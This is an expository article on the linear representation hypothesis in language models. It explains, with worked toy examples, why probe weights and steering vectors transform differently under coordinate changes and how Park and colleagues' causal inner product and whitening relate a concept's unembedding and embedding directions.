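# Unembedding and embedding directions of a concept: how probing and steering are related in language models

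## What are a probe and a steering vector, and why are they different kinds of object?

A language model predicts the next word of a text. To do this, it turns the text into lists of numbers, often several thousand entries long, and reworks them through a stack of layers. Researchers call each list an activation and treat it as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Much of the research on the inner workings of these models starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept people would recognise, such as the sex of the person a text is about or the language of the reply, corresponds to a direction in that space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

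Researchers use such directions in two ways. In probing, they use a direction to detect whether a concept is present in an activation. In steering, they add a direction to the activation while the model runs, to change what the model writes. A direction found by probing can also be used to steer. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) adds a probe's weights to a model's activations, or subtracts them, while the model describes an image. It reports that the description changes as intended and otherwise stays accurate. There is still reason to be wary of steering with a probe, because a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores them in the same format.

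### How the last layer produces a probability

The difference is easiest to see at the very end of the model, where the arithmetic is short. Two sets of vectors meet there. For the text so far, x, the last layer computes a context embedding λ(x). (In this literature "embedding" does not mean the vector that a model looks up for each input word at the start.) For each word y of the vocabulary, the model also has an unembedding vector γ(y), which training fixes and which stays the same whatever the text. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the probability of the next word as

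P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)).

To compute the dot product λᵀγ, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum is the word's logit, or raw score. The exponential makes every score positive, and the sign ∝ means that the model then divides by the total over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities sum to one. Together, these last two steps are called the softmax.

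Comparing two words makes the total drop out. The log-odds of "queen" against "king", meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, is just the difference of their logits:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)ᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

Log-odds of 0 mean that the two words are equally likely, and log-odds of 2 mean that "queen" is about 7.4 times as likely as "king".

An inner product is a rule that takes two vectors from the same space and returns a number, and it defines lengths and angles in that space. The most familiar one is the dot product, also called the Euclidean inner product. Others have the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way, depends on the choice of inner product. The logit λᵀγ pairs a vector from the space of contexts with a vector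 from the space of words, so it doesn't measure an angle in either space, even though it looks like an inner product.

### Probe, steering vector, mean difference

A probe is a weight vector w whose dot product with an activation λ, written wᵀλ, predicts whether a concept is present. The standard way to find w is logistic regression, which fits w and a constant c to labeled activations so that σ(wᵀλ + c) matches the labels as well as possible. Here σ is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds into a probability. A probe for sentiment, fitted on restaurant reviews, should give a high score to a review that praises the food and a low one to a complaint about the waiter.

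A steering vector is a vector v that one adds to an activation λ to change what the model does. The activation becomes λ + αv, where α sets the strength. For example, adding one such vector might turn an English reply into a French one. Park and colleagues also require that the addition change the intended concept without changing others, and much of the difficulty with steering is in keeping those other concepts unchanged.

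The mean difference, Δμ, is the average activation with the concept minus the average activation without it. For male⇒female, this could be the average context embedding of texts like "She is the" minus the average for texts like "He is the". Mean differences are one of the most common sources of steering vectors. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, which computes a mean difference at each layer and word position, then picks one of them as the steering vector.

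An activation is like a shopping basket described by two quantities, such as kilograms of apples and kilograms of flour. A probe is like a price list, which gives the euros per kilogram for each. The dot product of the basket and the price list is the bill, a single number. A steering vector is like a change to the basket, such as two more kilograms of apples. Adding the price list to the basket is meaningless, even though both are pairs of numbers, because the result depends on the units. If the shop starts selling apples in two-kilogram bags, the number of units in the basket halves and the price per unit doubles. The bill stays the same, but the sum of the basket and the price list now describes a different amount of apples.

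In mathematical terms, activations and their displacements belong to a vector space, and probes belong to its dual, the space of linear functions on that vector space. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, use the name Euclidean steering for the shortcut of adding a probe's weights to an activation, and call it "a basic type mismatch".

### The same model in other coordinates

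In a language model the change of units takes the following form. Choose any invertible matrix A and any constant vector b, and rewrite the model's last layer as

γ → Aγ + b,  λ → A⁻ᵀλ,

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. The new logit is (A⁻ᵀλ)ᵀ(Aγ + b) = λᵀγ + λᵀA⁻¹b. The extra term λᵀA⁻¹b is the same for every word, so the softmax cancels it, and every probability for every text is exactly what it was. Training rewards a model only for its probabilities, as Park and colleagues point out, so the training objective cannot single out one choice of A over another.

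This is the only freedom, according to a theorem that Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) restate in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. The theorem concerns two models of this form with the same vocabulary and the same number of dimensions. It assumes that in one of them the context embeddings span all the dimensions, and that the differences between word vectors do too. The two models then give identical probabilities on every text if and only if a change of coordinates of the kind above relates them.

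Under this change, activations become A⁻ᵀλ, so a probe's weights must become Aw to keep its score the same: (Aw)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀλ) = wᵀλ. A steering vector is a displacement of λ, so it changes as λ does, to A⁻ᵀv. The mean difference is a difference between averages of λ, so it also changes this way, to A⁻ᵀΔμ. It is therefore in the right space for steering, but that alone is a weak reason to use it, because a random displacement is in the right space too.

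Suppose we have a toy model with two dimensions and three words, and the matrix A = diag(2, 1), which doubles a vector's first entry and leaves the second unchanged. The words have unembedding vectors γ(king) = (0, 0), γ(queen) = (1, 1) and γ(roi) = (1, 0), where "roi" is French for "king". If the context embedding is λ = (−2, 1), the logits are 0, −1 and −2 respectively, so "king" is the most likely word. The difference γ(queen) − γ(king) = (1, 1) gives a probe w for male⇒female, which scores −1 on this context.

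In the new coordinates, "queen" is (2, 1), "roi" is (2, 0) and the context embedding is (−1, 1). The logits are still 0, −1 and −2. The probe's weights are now (2, 1), and its score is still −1. The change of coordinates therefore does not affect the output of the model or the probe.

Plain addition in the original coordinates moves λ by (1, 1). In the new coordinates it moves the context embedding by (2, 1), which is a move of (4, 1) when translated back into the original ones. In general, adding the weights after the change amounts to adding AᵀAw before it. Part of the discrepancy is mere strength, and one can remove it by scaling the second addition by 0.4, so that both raise the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by exactly 2. The results still differ:

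| Word | Before steering | Plain addition, original coordinates | Plain addition, new coordinates (scaled by 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 66.5% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| queen | 24.5% | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| roi | 9.0% | 9.0% | 15.3% |

In one description of the model, steering toward "female" swaps the probabilities of "king" and "queen" and leaves the French word's probability unchanged. In the other, which describes the same model, it also makes French more likely. The exact swap in the middle column is a coincidence. The log-odds of "roi" against "king" rise by 1 there and by 1.6 in the last column, and a different choice of A would give another figure. A proper steering vector such as v = (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1) in the new coordinates and has the same effect on all three words.

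When A is a rotation or a reflection, A⁻ᵀ equals A, so probes and steering vectors change in the same way. Someone who thinks of a change of coordinates as turning the axes will therefore miss the difference in how they change, which appears only when A stretches or shears the space.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tried such changes on small trained image classifiers, inserting an invertible matrix after a hidden layer and its inverse into the next layer. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations shifted by 0.13 on average. On a small convolutional network the shift was 0.05. Because Cain inserted the matrices by hand, the experiment shows how much the similarities can change without changing the predictions, but not which of the equivalent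 representations training tends to produce.

### Is there a way around the choice?

One might hope for some cleverer recipe than plain addition, a formula that takes any probe and returns a steering vector and that works the same in all coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that in two or more dimensions none exists, apart from the useless one that always returns zero. (A group action, in their title, is a rule for how each object changes under a set of reversible transformations. Their A acts on activations, so their probes change by A⁻ᵀ, the reverse of the convention here.)

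The proof fixes a probe w and considers only the changes of coordinates that leave w's entries the same. The recipe gets the same input before and after such a change, so it must return the same entries. Its output must therefore be a displacement that none of these changes alters. If w gives a displacement a nonzero score, some shear adds a component to which w gives a score of zero. If w gives a nonzero displacement a score of zero, some stretch makes it longer. The recipe can therefore return only the zero vector.

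An inner product gives a definite way to turn a function on the space, such as a probe, into a vector in it, such as a steering vector. Yao and colleagues show that, once the inner product is fixed, this conversion is consistent only under changes of coordinates that preserve lengths, or angles if only the vector's direction matters. Adding a probe's weights directly to an activation also relies on an inner product, namely the dot product in whatever coordinates training happened to produce.

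Yao and colleagues themselves raise a fair objection to this argument. Training produces one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about the actual model, even if other descriptions would do equally well. They grant this, but answer that the fact belongs to one training run until someone shows that it holds across others. The objection has more force than their answer suggests for someone who wants to steer one model, because plain addition in that model's coordinates is a definite intervention that one can test. But the argument removes any reason to expect, before testing, that addition will be the right intervention.

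The distinction also matters in practice when one moves a direction from one model to another, since each model has its own coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fit linear maps between the activations of different models on neutral text. They move a steering direction from model A to model B with the map from A to B, but they move a probe with the transpose of the map from B to A. They call these the steering law and the probe law, and the two agree if the map is a rotation.

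Even in fixed coordinates, the weights that best detect a concept may not be the right direction to add to produce it. Suppose the first entry of an activation is the concept plus some noise, and the second entry is the noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so w = (1, −1). Switching the concept on moves only the first entry, a displacement of (1, 0), whereas adding w would also lower the second entry, which is unrelated to the concept. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives this as its reason for building directions from averages instead of probe weights. Researchers who decode brain signals also know this problem. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* interprets a filter through its corresponding pattern, which shows how the signal's presumed source projects onto the scalp, rather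 than through its weights on each electrode, since some weights may only remove noise. The formula for the pattern is again an inverse transpose.

Converting a probe into a steering vector requires an inner product, which the model's probabilities do not determine. Park and colleagues propose choosing one based on meaning. Their causal inner product makes concepts that can vary independently, such as sex and language, orthogonal. The remaining questions are what conversion rule this gives and when the conversion can be skipped, since adding the probe directly sometimes works.

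## What are a concept's two directions, and what does each one do?

Park and colleagues (2024) define a concept's two directions separately, one among the word vectors and one among the context embeddings, and then propose an inner product that connects them. Both definitions depend on what counts as a concept.

### Concepts and counterfactual pairs

Park and colleagues define a concept as any factor that one can change in isolation. Formally, it is a hidden variable W that the context influences and that in turn influences the next word. They consider only concepts with two ordered values, so male⇒female has W = 0 for male and W = 1 for female. The order determines the sign of the concept's direction, so the direction for female⇒male is the negative of the direction for male⇒female.

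They adapted this idea from work on image generators by Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*. In that paper's model, a person captioning an image first reduces it to a few high-level variables and then writes the caption from them. A concept is anything that can be computed from those variables. This includes whether the image shows a mathematician but not whether its fourteenth pixel is red.

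Nobody can observe W directly, so Park and colleagues specify a concept by its counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of outputs (Y(0), Y(1)) that differ only in W. For male⇒female, these include ("king", "queen") and ("man", "woman"). Park and colleagues assume that the word alone determines the value of W, so "king" always means W = 0. A word such as "friend" belongs to no pair for this concept, and the definitions below do not constrain it.

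Some features have no obvious pairs. Lee and colleagues give the example of a Golden Gate Bridge feature that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It is hard to name a word that differs from "Golden Gate Bridge" only in not being about the bridge. Lee and colleagues also point out that one study of gender may use word pairs like "king" and "queen" while another uses sentences about a nurse, so a result from one may not carry over to the other.

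Two concepts W and Z are causally separable when an output Y(w, z) exists for every combination of their values. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because no word can be both French and Russian. Wang and colleagues use a stricter test, under which each concept must control its own part of the output. In their example, species (deer or human) and sex fail because male deer have antlers and men do not, and their method for editing images broke down on this pair. Causal separability for words is a fairly lenient requirement, which species and sex meet because English has "man", "woman", "stag" and "doe".

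### The unembedding direction measures the concept

A vector γ̄_W is the unembedding direction of W if, for every counterfactual pair,

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = αγ̄_W with some α > 0.

So the step from "king" to "queen" must point in the same direction as the step from "man" to "woman". The steps may have different lengths, which is why α can depend on the pair. Only the direction of γ̄_W is meaningful, because we can multiply γ̄_W by any positive number and adjust α to match.

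The measurement theorem states that γ̄_W works as a probe. For "king" and "queen" the proof is a single substitution. Recall that their log-odds are λᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)). By the definition of γ̄_W, the difference in brackets is αγ̄_W, so

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = αλᵀγ̄_W.

This is a logistic regression on the context embedding with weights αγ̄_W and a constant of zero. The paper's paraphrase of the theorem has "king" where the formula gives "queen". The proof needs the softmax, so it holds only at the last layer. Lee and colleagues stress this restriction because other researchers have applied the result to earlier layers.

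For a single pair of words, the theorem is almost trivial. In any softmax model, whatever it has learned, the dot product of the context's embedding with γ(queen) − γ(king) gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king". The theorem is substantive because the definition requires one direction to work for every pair that differs in the concept.

That requirement is stronger than it looks. Park and colleagues mention that α may differ between {"king", "queen"} and {"roi", "reine"}. If English⇒French also has an unembedding direction γ̄_Z, though, and it is not parallel to γ̄_W, the two pairs must share the same α. One can get from "king" to "reine" through "queen" or through "roi". Both routes consist of one step along γ̄_W and one along γ̄_Z, and they can only end at the same point if the matching steps have equal lengths. The four word vectors therefore form an exact parallelogram, and it follows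 that

P(king) × P(reine) = P(queen) × P(roi)

in every context. A model that satisfies the definition exactly could never find "king" and "reine" both likely and the other two words both unlikely. A real model can at best come close to this.

Whether the steps are parallel can also depend on parts of the word vectors that don't affect the output. An invertible change of coordinates keeps parallel vectors parallel, so the definition still applies afterward. But the theorem that equivalent models differ only by such a change assumes that the context embeddings span all the dimensions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. If no context embedding has a component along some axis, the word vectors' entries on that axis never affect a logit. Two models can then give identical probabilities even though "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus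 "man" in only one of them. The paper proves that, under suitable conditions, a linear property of this kind holds either in all models with the same probabilities or in none of them.

### The embedding direction changes the concept

The embedding direction comes from pairs of contexts instead of pairs of words. Park and colleagues use "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The idea is that the two contexts differ in how likely they make a female word and in nothing else. A vector λ̄_W is the embedding direction of W if λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ̄_W for every two context embeddings that satisfy

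P(W = 1 | λ₁) / P(W = 1 | λ₀) > 1 and P(W, Z | λ₁) / P(W, Z | λ₀) = P(W | λ₁) / P(W | λ₀)

for every concept Z that is causally separable with W.

The inequality means that λ₁ makes a female word more likely than λ₀ does. Since P(W, Z) = P(W) × P(Z | W), P(W) cancels on both sides of the equation, leaving P(Z | W, λ₁) = P(Z | W, λ₀). This form appears on a poster by Park, Choe and Veitch, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*. If Z is English⇒French, French words must make up the same share of the female words in both contexts, and the same must hold for the male words.

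A lemma connects this definition to the word vectors. If Z is any concept separable with W, then

λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z = 0.

To prove it, take two contexts that satisfy the conditions and let δ = λ₁ − λ₀, which is a positive multiple of λ̄_W. Consider only the four words of the grid.

1. Among the male words, the share of French is the same in both contexts, so the log-odds of "roi" against "king" are the same too. By the measurement theorem for Z, those log-odds are βλᵀγ̄_Z with some β > 0. They can stay the same only if δᵀγ̄_Z = 0.
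2. The odds of a female word are higher in λ₁. Since the shares of French within each sex have not moved, the odds of "queen" against "king" rise by the same factor. Their logarithm is αλᵀγ̄_W, so δᵀγ̄_W > 0.

Both facts carry over from δ to λ̄_W, because scaling by a positive number changes neither.

The intervention theorem now takes two lines. Add cλ̄_W to a context embedding λ, where c sets the strength. By the measurement theorem, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" become

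α(λ + cλ̄_W)ᵀγ̄_W = αλᵀγ̄_W + cα(λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_W),

and those of "roi" against "king" become

β(λ + cλ̄_W)ᵀγ̄_Z = βλᵀγ̄_Z + cβ(λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z) = βλᵀγ̄_Z.

The log-odds of "queen" rise linearly with c, since λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_W is positive, while the log-odds of "roi" do not depend on c. The same argument works for every other separable concept, in any context and at any strength. However, it covers only the odds within counterfactual pairs, so the theorem does not limit how adding λ̄_W changes the probability of "friend".

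### Four words in two dimensions

Here is an example invented for illustration, with new coordinates that have nothing to do with those of the earlier toy model. The context embeddings and word vectors have two entries, and the vocabulary has four words:

- γ(king) = (0, 0)
- γ(queen) = (1, 0)
- γ(roi) = (0.8, 0.6)
- γ(reine) = (1.8, 0.6)

The steps from "king" to "queen" and from "roi" to "reine" are both (1, 0), so the unembedding direction of male⇒female is γ̄_W = (1, 0). By the same reasoning, the unembedding direction of English⇒French is γ̄_Z = (0.8, 0.6). The angle between the two directions is about 37 degrees.

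Suppose we steer with the probe by adding (1, 0) to the context embedding. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" rise by (1, 0)ᵀ(1, 0) = 1, as intended. But the log-odds of "roi" against "king" also rise, by (1, 0)ᵀ(0.8, 0.6) = 0.8, so the model becomes more likely to answer in French.

The lemma shows how to avoid this. We need a vector (a, b) with a > 0 and 0.8a + 0.6b = 0. Setting a = 1 gives b = −4/3. Adding λ̄_W = (1, −4/3) raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 1 and leaves those of "roi" against "king" unchanged, because 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

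The table gives the probabilities for a context embedding of (−1, 0), which at first favours "king".

| | Before steering | After adding (1, 0) | After adding (1, −4/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 50.4% | 25.0% | 34.5% |
| queen | 18.6% | 25.0% | 34.5% |
| roi | 22.7% | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| reine | 8.3% | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| Female words together | 26.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| French words together | 31.0% | 50.0% | 31.0% |

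Adding either the probe or the embedding direction raises the female words from 26.9% to 50%. Adding the probe also raises the French words from 31% to 50%, but adding the embedding direction does not change them.

The two directions swap roles when they are applied to words instead of contexts, so γ̄_W changes a word's sex and λ̄_W measures it. Adding γ̄_W to the vector for "king" gives the vector for "queen", and adding it to "roi" gives "reine". The dot products of λ̄_W with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" are 0, 1, 0 and 1, which separates the female words from the male ones regardless of language. The dot products of γ̄_W with the same words are 0, 1, 0.8 and 1.8, so the male French word "roi" scores nearly as high as "queen".

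### Why one direction needs more information than the other

In this example, we needed only "king" and "queen" to find γ̄_W, but we also needed the position of "roi" to find λ̄_W. If "roi" were at (−0.6, 0.8) and "reine" at (0.4, 0.8), the unembedding direction of male⇒female would still be (1, 0), but its embedding direction would be (1, 0.75). The second entry of the embedding direction would have changed sign even though the English words had not moved.

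The difference arises because the words in a counterfactual pair differ only in the concept, so subtracting "king" from "queen" removes whatever they share, including their language. A displacement of the context embedding shifts the logits of all words at once, so it can also shift French words relative to English ones unless a condition rules this out. Each separable concept Z adds one such condition, λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z = 0.

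In d dimensions, d − 1 of these conditions are needed to determine λ̄_W up to its length. Park and colleagues prove this as the converse of the lemma, for d − 1 concepts that are each separable with W and whose unembedding directions, together with γ̄_W, form a basis. Their main test model, a seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, has 4,096 dimensions, so this would require the directions of 4,095 other concepts.

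There can also be too many conditions for an embedding direction to exist. Suppose the two-dimensional example had a third concept, such as lower⇒upper case, that was separable with male⇒female and had an unembedding direction of (0, 1). Then λ̄_W would need b = 0 and 0.8a + 0.6b = 0, and only the zero vector satisfies both. Male⇒female would have an unembedding direction but no embedding direction. In general, a space with d dimensions can hold at most d mutually separable concepts that all have both directions, because the lemma makes their unembedding directions linearly independent. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, the conditions cannot hold exactly for all of them.

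Even when λ̄_W exists, it may be long. In the example, the probe has length 1 and λ̄_W has length 5/3, although both raise the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by the same amount. If the angle between the sex and language directions were 10 degrees instead of 37, λ̄_W would be nearly six times as long as the probe. Changing one concept without the other therefore requires a much larger intervention when the word vectors for the two concepts point in similar directions.

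### In what sense γ̄_W is an ideal probe

A probe fitted to labeled contexts can pick up anything that correlates with the concept in the data. Park and colleagues imagine a body of text in which French passages are disproportionately about men. A male⇒female probe trained on this text could learn to treat French as evidence for "male". Sadeghi and Becker likewise warn that a direction can predict a concept well by exploiting correlated variation. The unembedding direction comes from word pairs rather than a sample of contexts, so it contains no such correlation. Park and colleagues conclude that it "might be viewed as an ideal probing representation."

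Applied to English⇒French, the lemma gives λ̄_Zᵀγ̄_W = 0, so a displacement that changes only the language does not affect the score of γ̄_W. In the four-word example, λ̄_Z is (0, 5/3), which raises the log-odds of "roi" against "king" by 1 and leaves those of "queen" against "king" unchanged. Adding λ̄_Z does not change the score of the probe (1, 0), but it would lower the score of a trained probe with weights (1, −0.3), which has learned to associate French with men, by 0.5.

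This is an ideal for one purpose, measuring what the model will do with a pair such as "king" and "queen". For telling whether a document is about a woman, a probe that uses correlations may work better, as long as the correlations also hold in the documents it is used on. Three of the same people have since become more cautious about the word "ideal". In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues write that it is generally unclear what makes an ideal probe or how best to find one, and they assume that a good probe is available.

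The embedding direction λ̄_W is harder to find in practice. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to find contexts that differ in only one concept, and nobody has a list of 4,095 suitable concepts for LLaMA-2. They therefore calculate λ̄_W from the unembedding direction γ̄_W and the covariance of the model's word vectors, which requires an additional assumption about how concepts are distributed over the vocabulary.

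## How does the causal inner product turn one direction into the other?

The lemma's two conditions, λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z = 0 for every separable Z, are impractical to solve one concept at a time. Park and colleagues found a single matrix that converts γ̄_W into λ̄_W for every concept. One can compute it from the model's word vectors without running the model on any text.

### An inner product that makes separable concepts orthogonal

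Any inner product on differences between word vectors has the form

⟨γ̄, γ̄′⟩ = γ̄ᵀMγ̄′,

where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. Park and colleagues call the inner product causal if ⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩ = 0 for every two causally separable concepts W and Z. Under a causal inner product male⇒female and English⇒French are at right angles, even if the angle between them is 37 degrees under the ordinary dot product.

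This definition involves only word vectors. The unification theorem connects it to steering. If M is the matrix of a causal inner product, then Mγ̄_W is the embedding direction of W. To prove this, one checks the two conditions.

- (Mγ̄_W)ᵀγ̄_W = γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_W > 0, because M gives every nonzero vector a positive length.
- (Mγ̄_W)ᵀγ̄_Z = γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_Z = 0 for every separable Z, because the inner product is causal.

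If d − 1 concepts are separable from W and their directions form a basis together with γ̄_W, then only one direction meets both conditions, so Mγ̄_W must point in the same direction as λ̄_W.

Mathematicians call the map from γ̄ to Mγ̄ the Riesz isomorphism. A context embedding acts as a linear function on words, because it takes a word vector and returns a logit. With an inner product, a difference between word vectors also defines a linear function, which takes a word vector and returns its inner product with that difference. In a finite-dimensional space, every linear function arises this way from exactly one vector. The inner product therefore pairs each change of word with one change of context, and multiplying by M converts the first into the second.

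In the shopping comparison, M turns a price list into a basket. Prices are in euros per kilogram and baskets in kilograms, so the entries of M must be in square kilograms per euro. Plain addition amounts to M = I, the identity matrix, which treats a euro per kilogram as if it were a kilogram.

### Computing the matrix from the vocabulary

Nearly all the information about M has to come from something other than measured concept directions. In principle, one could measure the directions of many concepts and look for an M that makes the separable pairs orthogonal, where each pair gives one equation. But the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested form only 351 pairs, some of which are not separable, and M has 8,390,656 independent entries for LLaMA-2.

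Park and colleagues derive the causal inner product from the vocabulary. The dot product λ̄_Wᵀγ scores a word on concept W, and in the four-word example it gave "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" the scores 0, 1, 0 and 1. If we draw a word uniformly at random, knowing that it is French barely helps us predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. Park and colleagues therefore assume that a random word's scores on two separable concepts are statistically independent, though their proof only needs the scores to be uncorrelated.

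The derivation also assumes there are d concepts, all separable from one another, whose unembedding directions form a basis. The columns of the matrix G are these directions γ̄ₖ, each scaled so that ⟨γ̄ₖ, γ̄ₖ⟩ = 1. Cov(γ), the vocabulary covariance, measures how the entries of the word vectors vary together, with every word weighted equally.

1. The columns of G have length 1 and are orthogonal under the causal inner product, so GᵀMG = I. Solving for M gives M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
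2. By the unification theorem, the embedding directions are the columns of MG. The covariances of their scores form the matrix (MG)ᵀCov(γ)(MG). By the assumption, this matrix is diagonal. Call it D⁻¹.
3. By step 1, MG = G⁻ᵀ. Step 2 then becomes G⁻¹Cov(γ)G⁻ᵀ = D⁻¹, or Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ. Inverting both sides gives GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D.

The k-th diagonal entry of D is one divided by the variance of the k-th concept's score. The assumptions leave these d numbers free. Orthogonality imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions on the d(d + 1)/2 independent entries of M, and the difference is d. Park and colleagues admit that they have no principle for choosing D, and set D = I. Then Cov(γ) = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, and the conversion rule is

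λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W.

The arbitrary choice does no harm when one steers with a concept from the basis. Write eₖ for the vector with a 1 in place k and zeros elsewhere, so that γ̄ₖ = Geₖ. By step 3, Cov(γ)⁻¹ = G⁻ᵀDG⁻¹ for whatever D is the right one, and therefore

Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ₖ = G⁻ᵀDeₖ = Dₖ G⁻ᵀeₖ = Dₖ Mγ̄ₖ,

where Dₖ is the k-th diagonal entry. The rule with D = I returns the true embedding direction multiplied by a positive number, and anyone who steers has to choose the strength anyway. The choice does matter for a direction that mixes several basis concepts, such as the step from "king" to "reine". A different D would weight the sex part and the language part differently, and the resulting vector would turn.

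### The rule applied to four words

The four words of the earlier example were at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (1.8, 0.6). Their mean is (0.9, 0.3), and their covariance matrix has the rows (0.41, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.09). This is exactly ¼GGᵀ if the columns of G are the two steps (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The inverse has the rows (4, −5.33) and (−5.33, 18.22), so

Cov(γ)⁻¹(1, 0) = (4, −5.33) = 4 × (1, −4/3).

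That is the embedding direction (1, −4/3) from before, four times as long. The factor of 4 is the entry of D. Half the words score 0 on male⇒female and half score 1, so the variance of the score is ¼. For English⇒French, the rule gives 4 × (0, 5/3), which is again the direction that the lemma requires.

The earlier calculation required knowing which word was the French counterpart of "king". This one uses only the male⇒female step and the positions of four unlabeled words. The covariance supplies the missing information about language, provided that sex and language are uncorrelated in the vocabulary.

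The rule also gives the same displacement whichever coordinates we use. Yao and colleagues proved that no rule can do this from the probe alone, but this one also uses the word vectors, which change along with the probe. When γ becomes Aγ + b, the constant b drops out of the covariance, and Cov(γ) becomes A Cov(γ)Aᵀ. The converted vector becomes A⁻ᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, which is how a displacement of the context embedding should change. In the earlier model with only "king", "queen" and "roi", the rule converts the probe (1, 1) to (3, 3). After the change A = diag(2, 1), it converts the probe (2, 1) to (1.5, 3), which is the same displacement in the new coordinates.

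The result can be consistent and still be wrong. Adding (3, 3) in that model raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 6, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" against "king" by 3. The assumption fails because the vocabulary contains no French word for a woman, which makes sex and language correlated.

### Coordinates in which the two directions coincide

One can also use the covariance to choose coordinates instead of a conversion. Let S be the symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues whose square is Cov(γ), and rewrite the last layer as

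g(y) = S⁻¹γ(y),  l(x) = Sλ(x).

Every logit stays the same, because l(x)ᵀg(y) = λ(x)ᵀSS⁻¹γ(y) = λ(x)ᵀγ(y). The unembedding direction becomes S⁻¹γ̄_W, and the embedding direction becomes the same vector, since Sλ̄_W = S·S⁻²γ̄_W = S⁻¹γ̄_W. In these coordinates a concept has one direction for both probing and steering, so adding the probe is the right way to steer.

The word vectors now have the identity matrix as their covariance, so the vocabulary spreads equally in all directions. Statisticians call this step whitening. Any other change of coordinates A that whitens the vocabulary differs from S⁻¹ only by a rotation or reflection, which affects probes and steering vectors alike. For the four words, a convenient choice is A = 2G⁻¹:

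| Word | Original coordinates | Whitened coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| roi | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 2) |
| reine | (1.8, 0.6) | (2, 2) |

In whitened coordinates, the slanted parallelogram becomes a square, and the step from "king" to "queen" and the converted steering vector are both (2, 0). Adding a probe after a change of coordinates A is the same as adding AᵀA times the probe in the original coordinates. For any whitening, AᵀA = Cov(γ)⁻¹, so the conversion rule is the same as adding the probe directly in whitened coordinates.

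### How far the assumptions hold

The unification theorem requires only that each concept have d − 1 separable partners that complete a basis, and the partners need not be separable from one another. The explicit formula requires d concepts that are all mutually separable, which for LLaMA-2 means 4,096 of them. By Park and colleagues' definition, verb tense and noun plurality are not separable, because they apply to different kinds of word. Neither are verb tense and male⇒female, if the latter covers only nouns. A vocabulary of single words is unlikely to contain thousands of concepts that all combine freely, so the formula's premise is hard to believe as stated.

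The rule can still be right for a particular concept. The equation λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W holds up to scale exactly when Cov(γ)λ̄_W, the covariance between a word's vector and its score on λ̄_W, is a positive multiple of γ̄_W. So the rule works for male⇒female if words with a high female score differ from words with a low one, on average, only along γ̄_W. It fails if the high-scoring words also tend to be, say, more English or more often capitalised. Checking this would require a λ̄_W obtained without the rule.

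No inner product can make more than d concepts mutually orthogonal, so beyond that number the conversion can at best be approximate. But the number of directions that can be nearly orthogonal grows exponentially with d. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost perpendicular. However, if both vectors have lengths close to 1, they must be closely aligned.

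In the four-word example, the cosine between the two directions is one divided by the length of λ̄_W, or 0.6. The conversion therefore makes the most difference for concepts that need long steering vectors.

Counting every word equally is also a modelling choice. Park and colleagues sample from the vocabulary rather than from ordinary text to avoid accidental correlations that text may contain. Suppose we instead weight the four words by frequency, with 40% for "king", 40% for "queen", 15% for "roi" and 5% for "reine". The covariance then converts (1, 0) to a multiple of (1, −11/12). For every 1 this vector adds to the log-odds of "queen" against "king", it adds 0.25 to those of "roi" against "king". That is closer to the ideal of zero than the 0.8 from plain addition.

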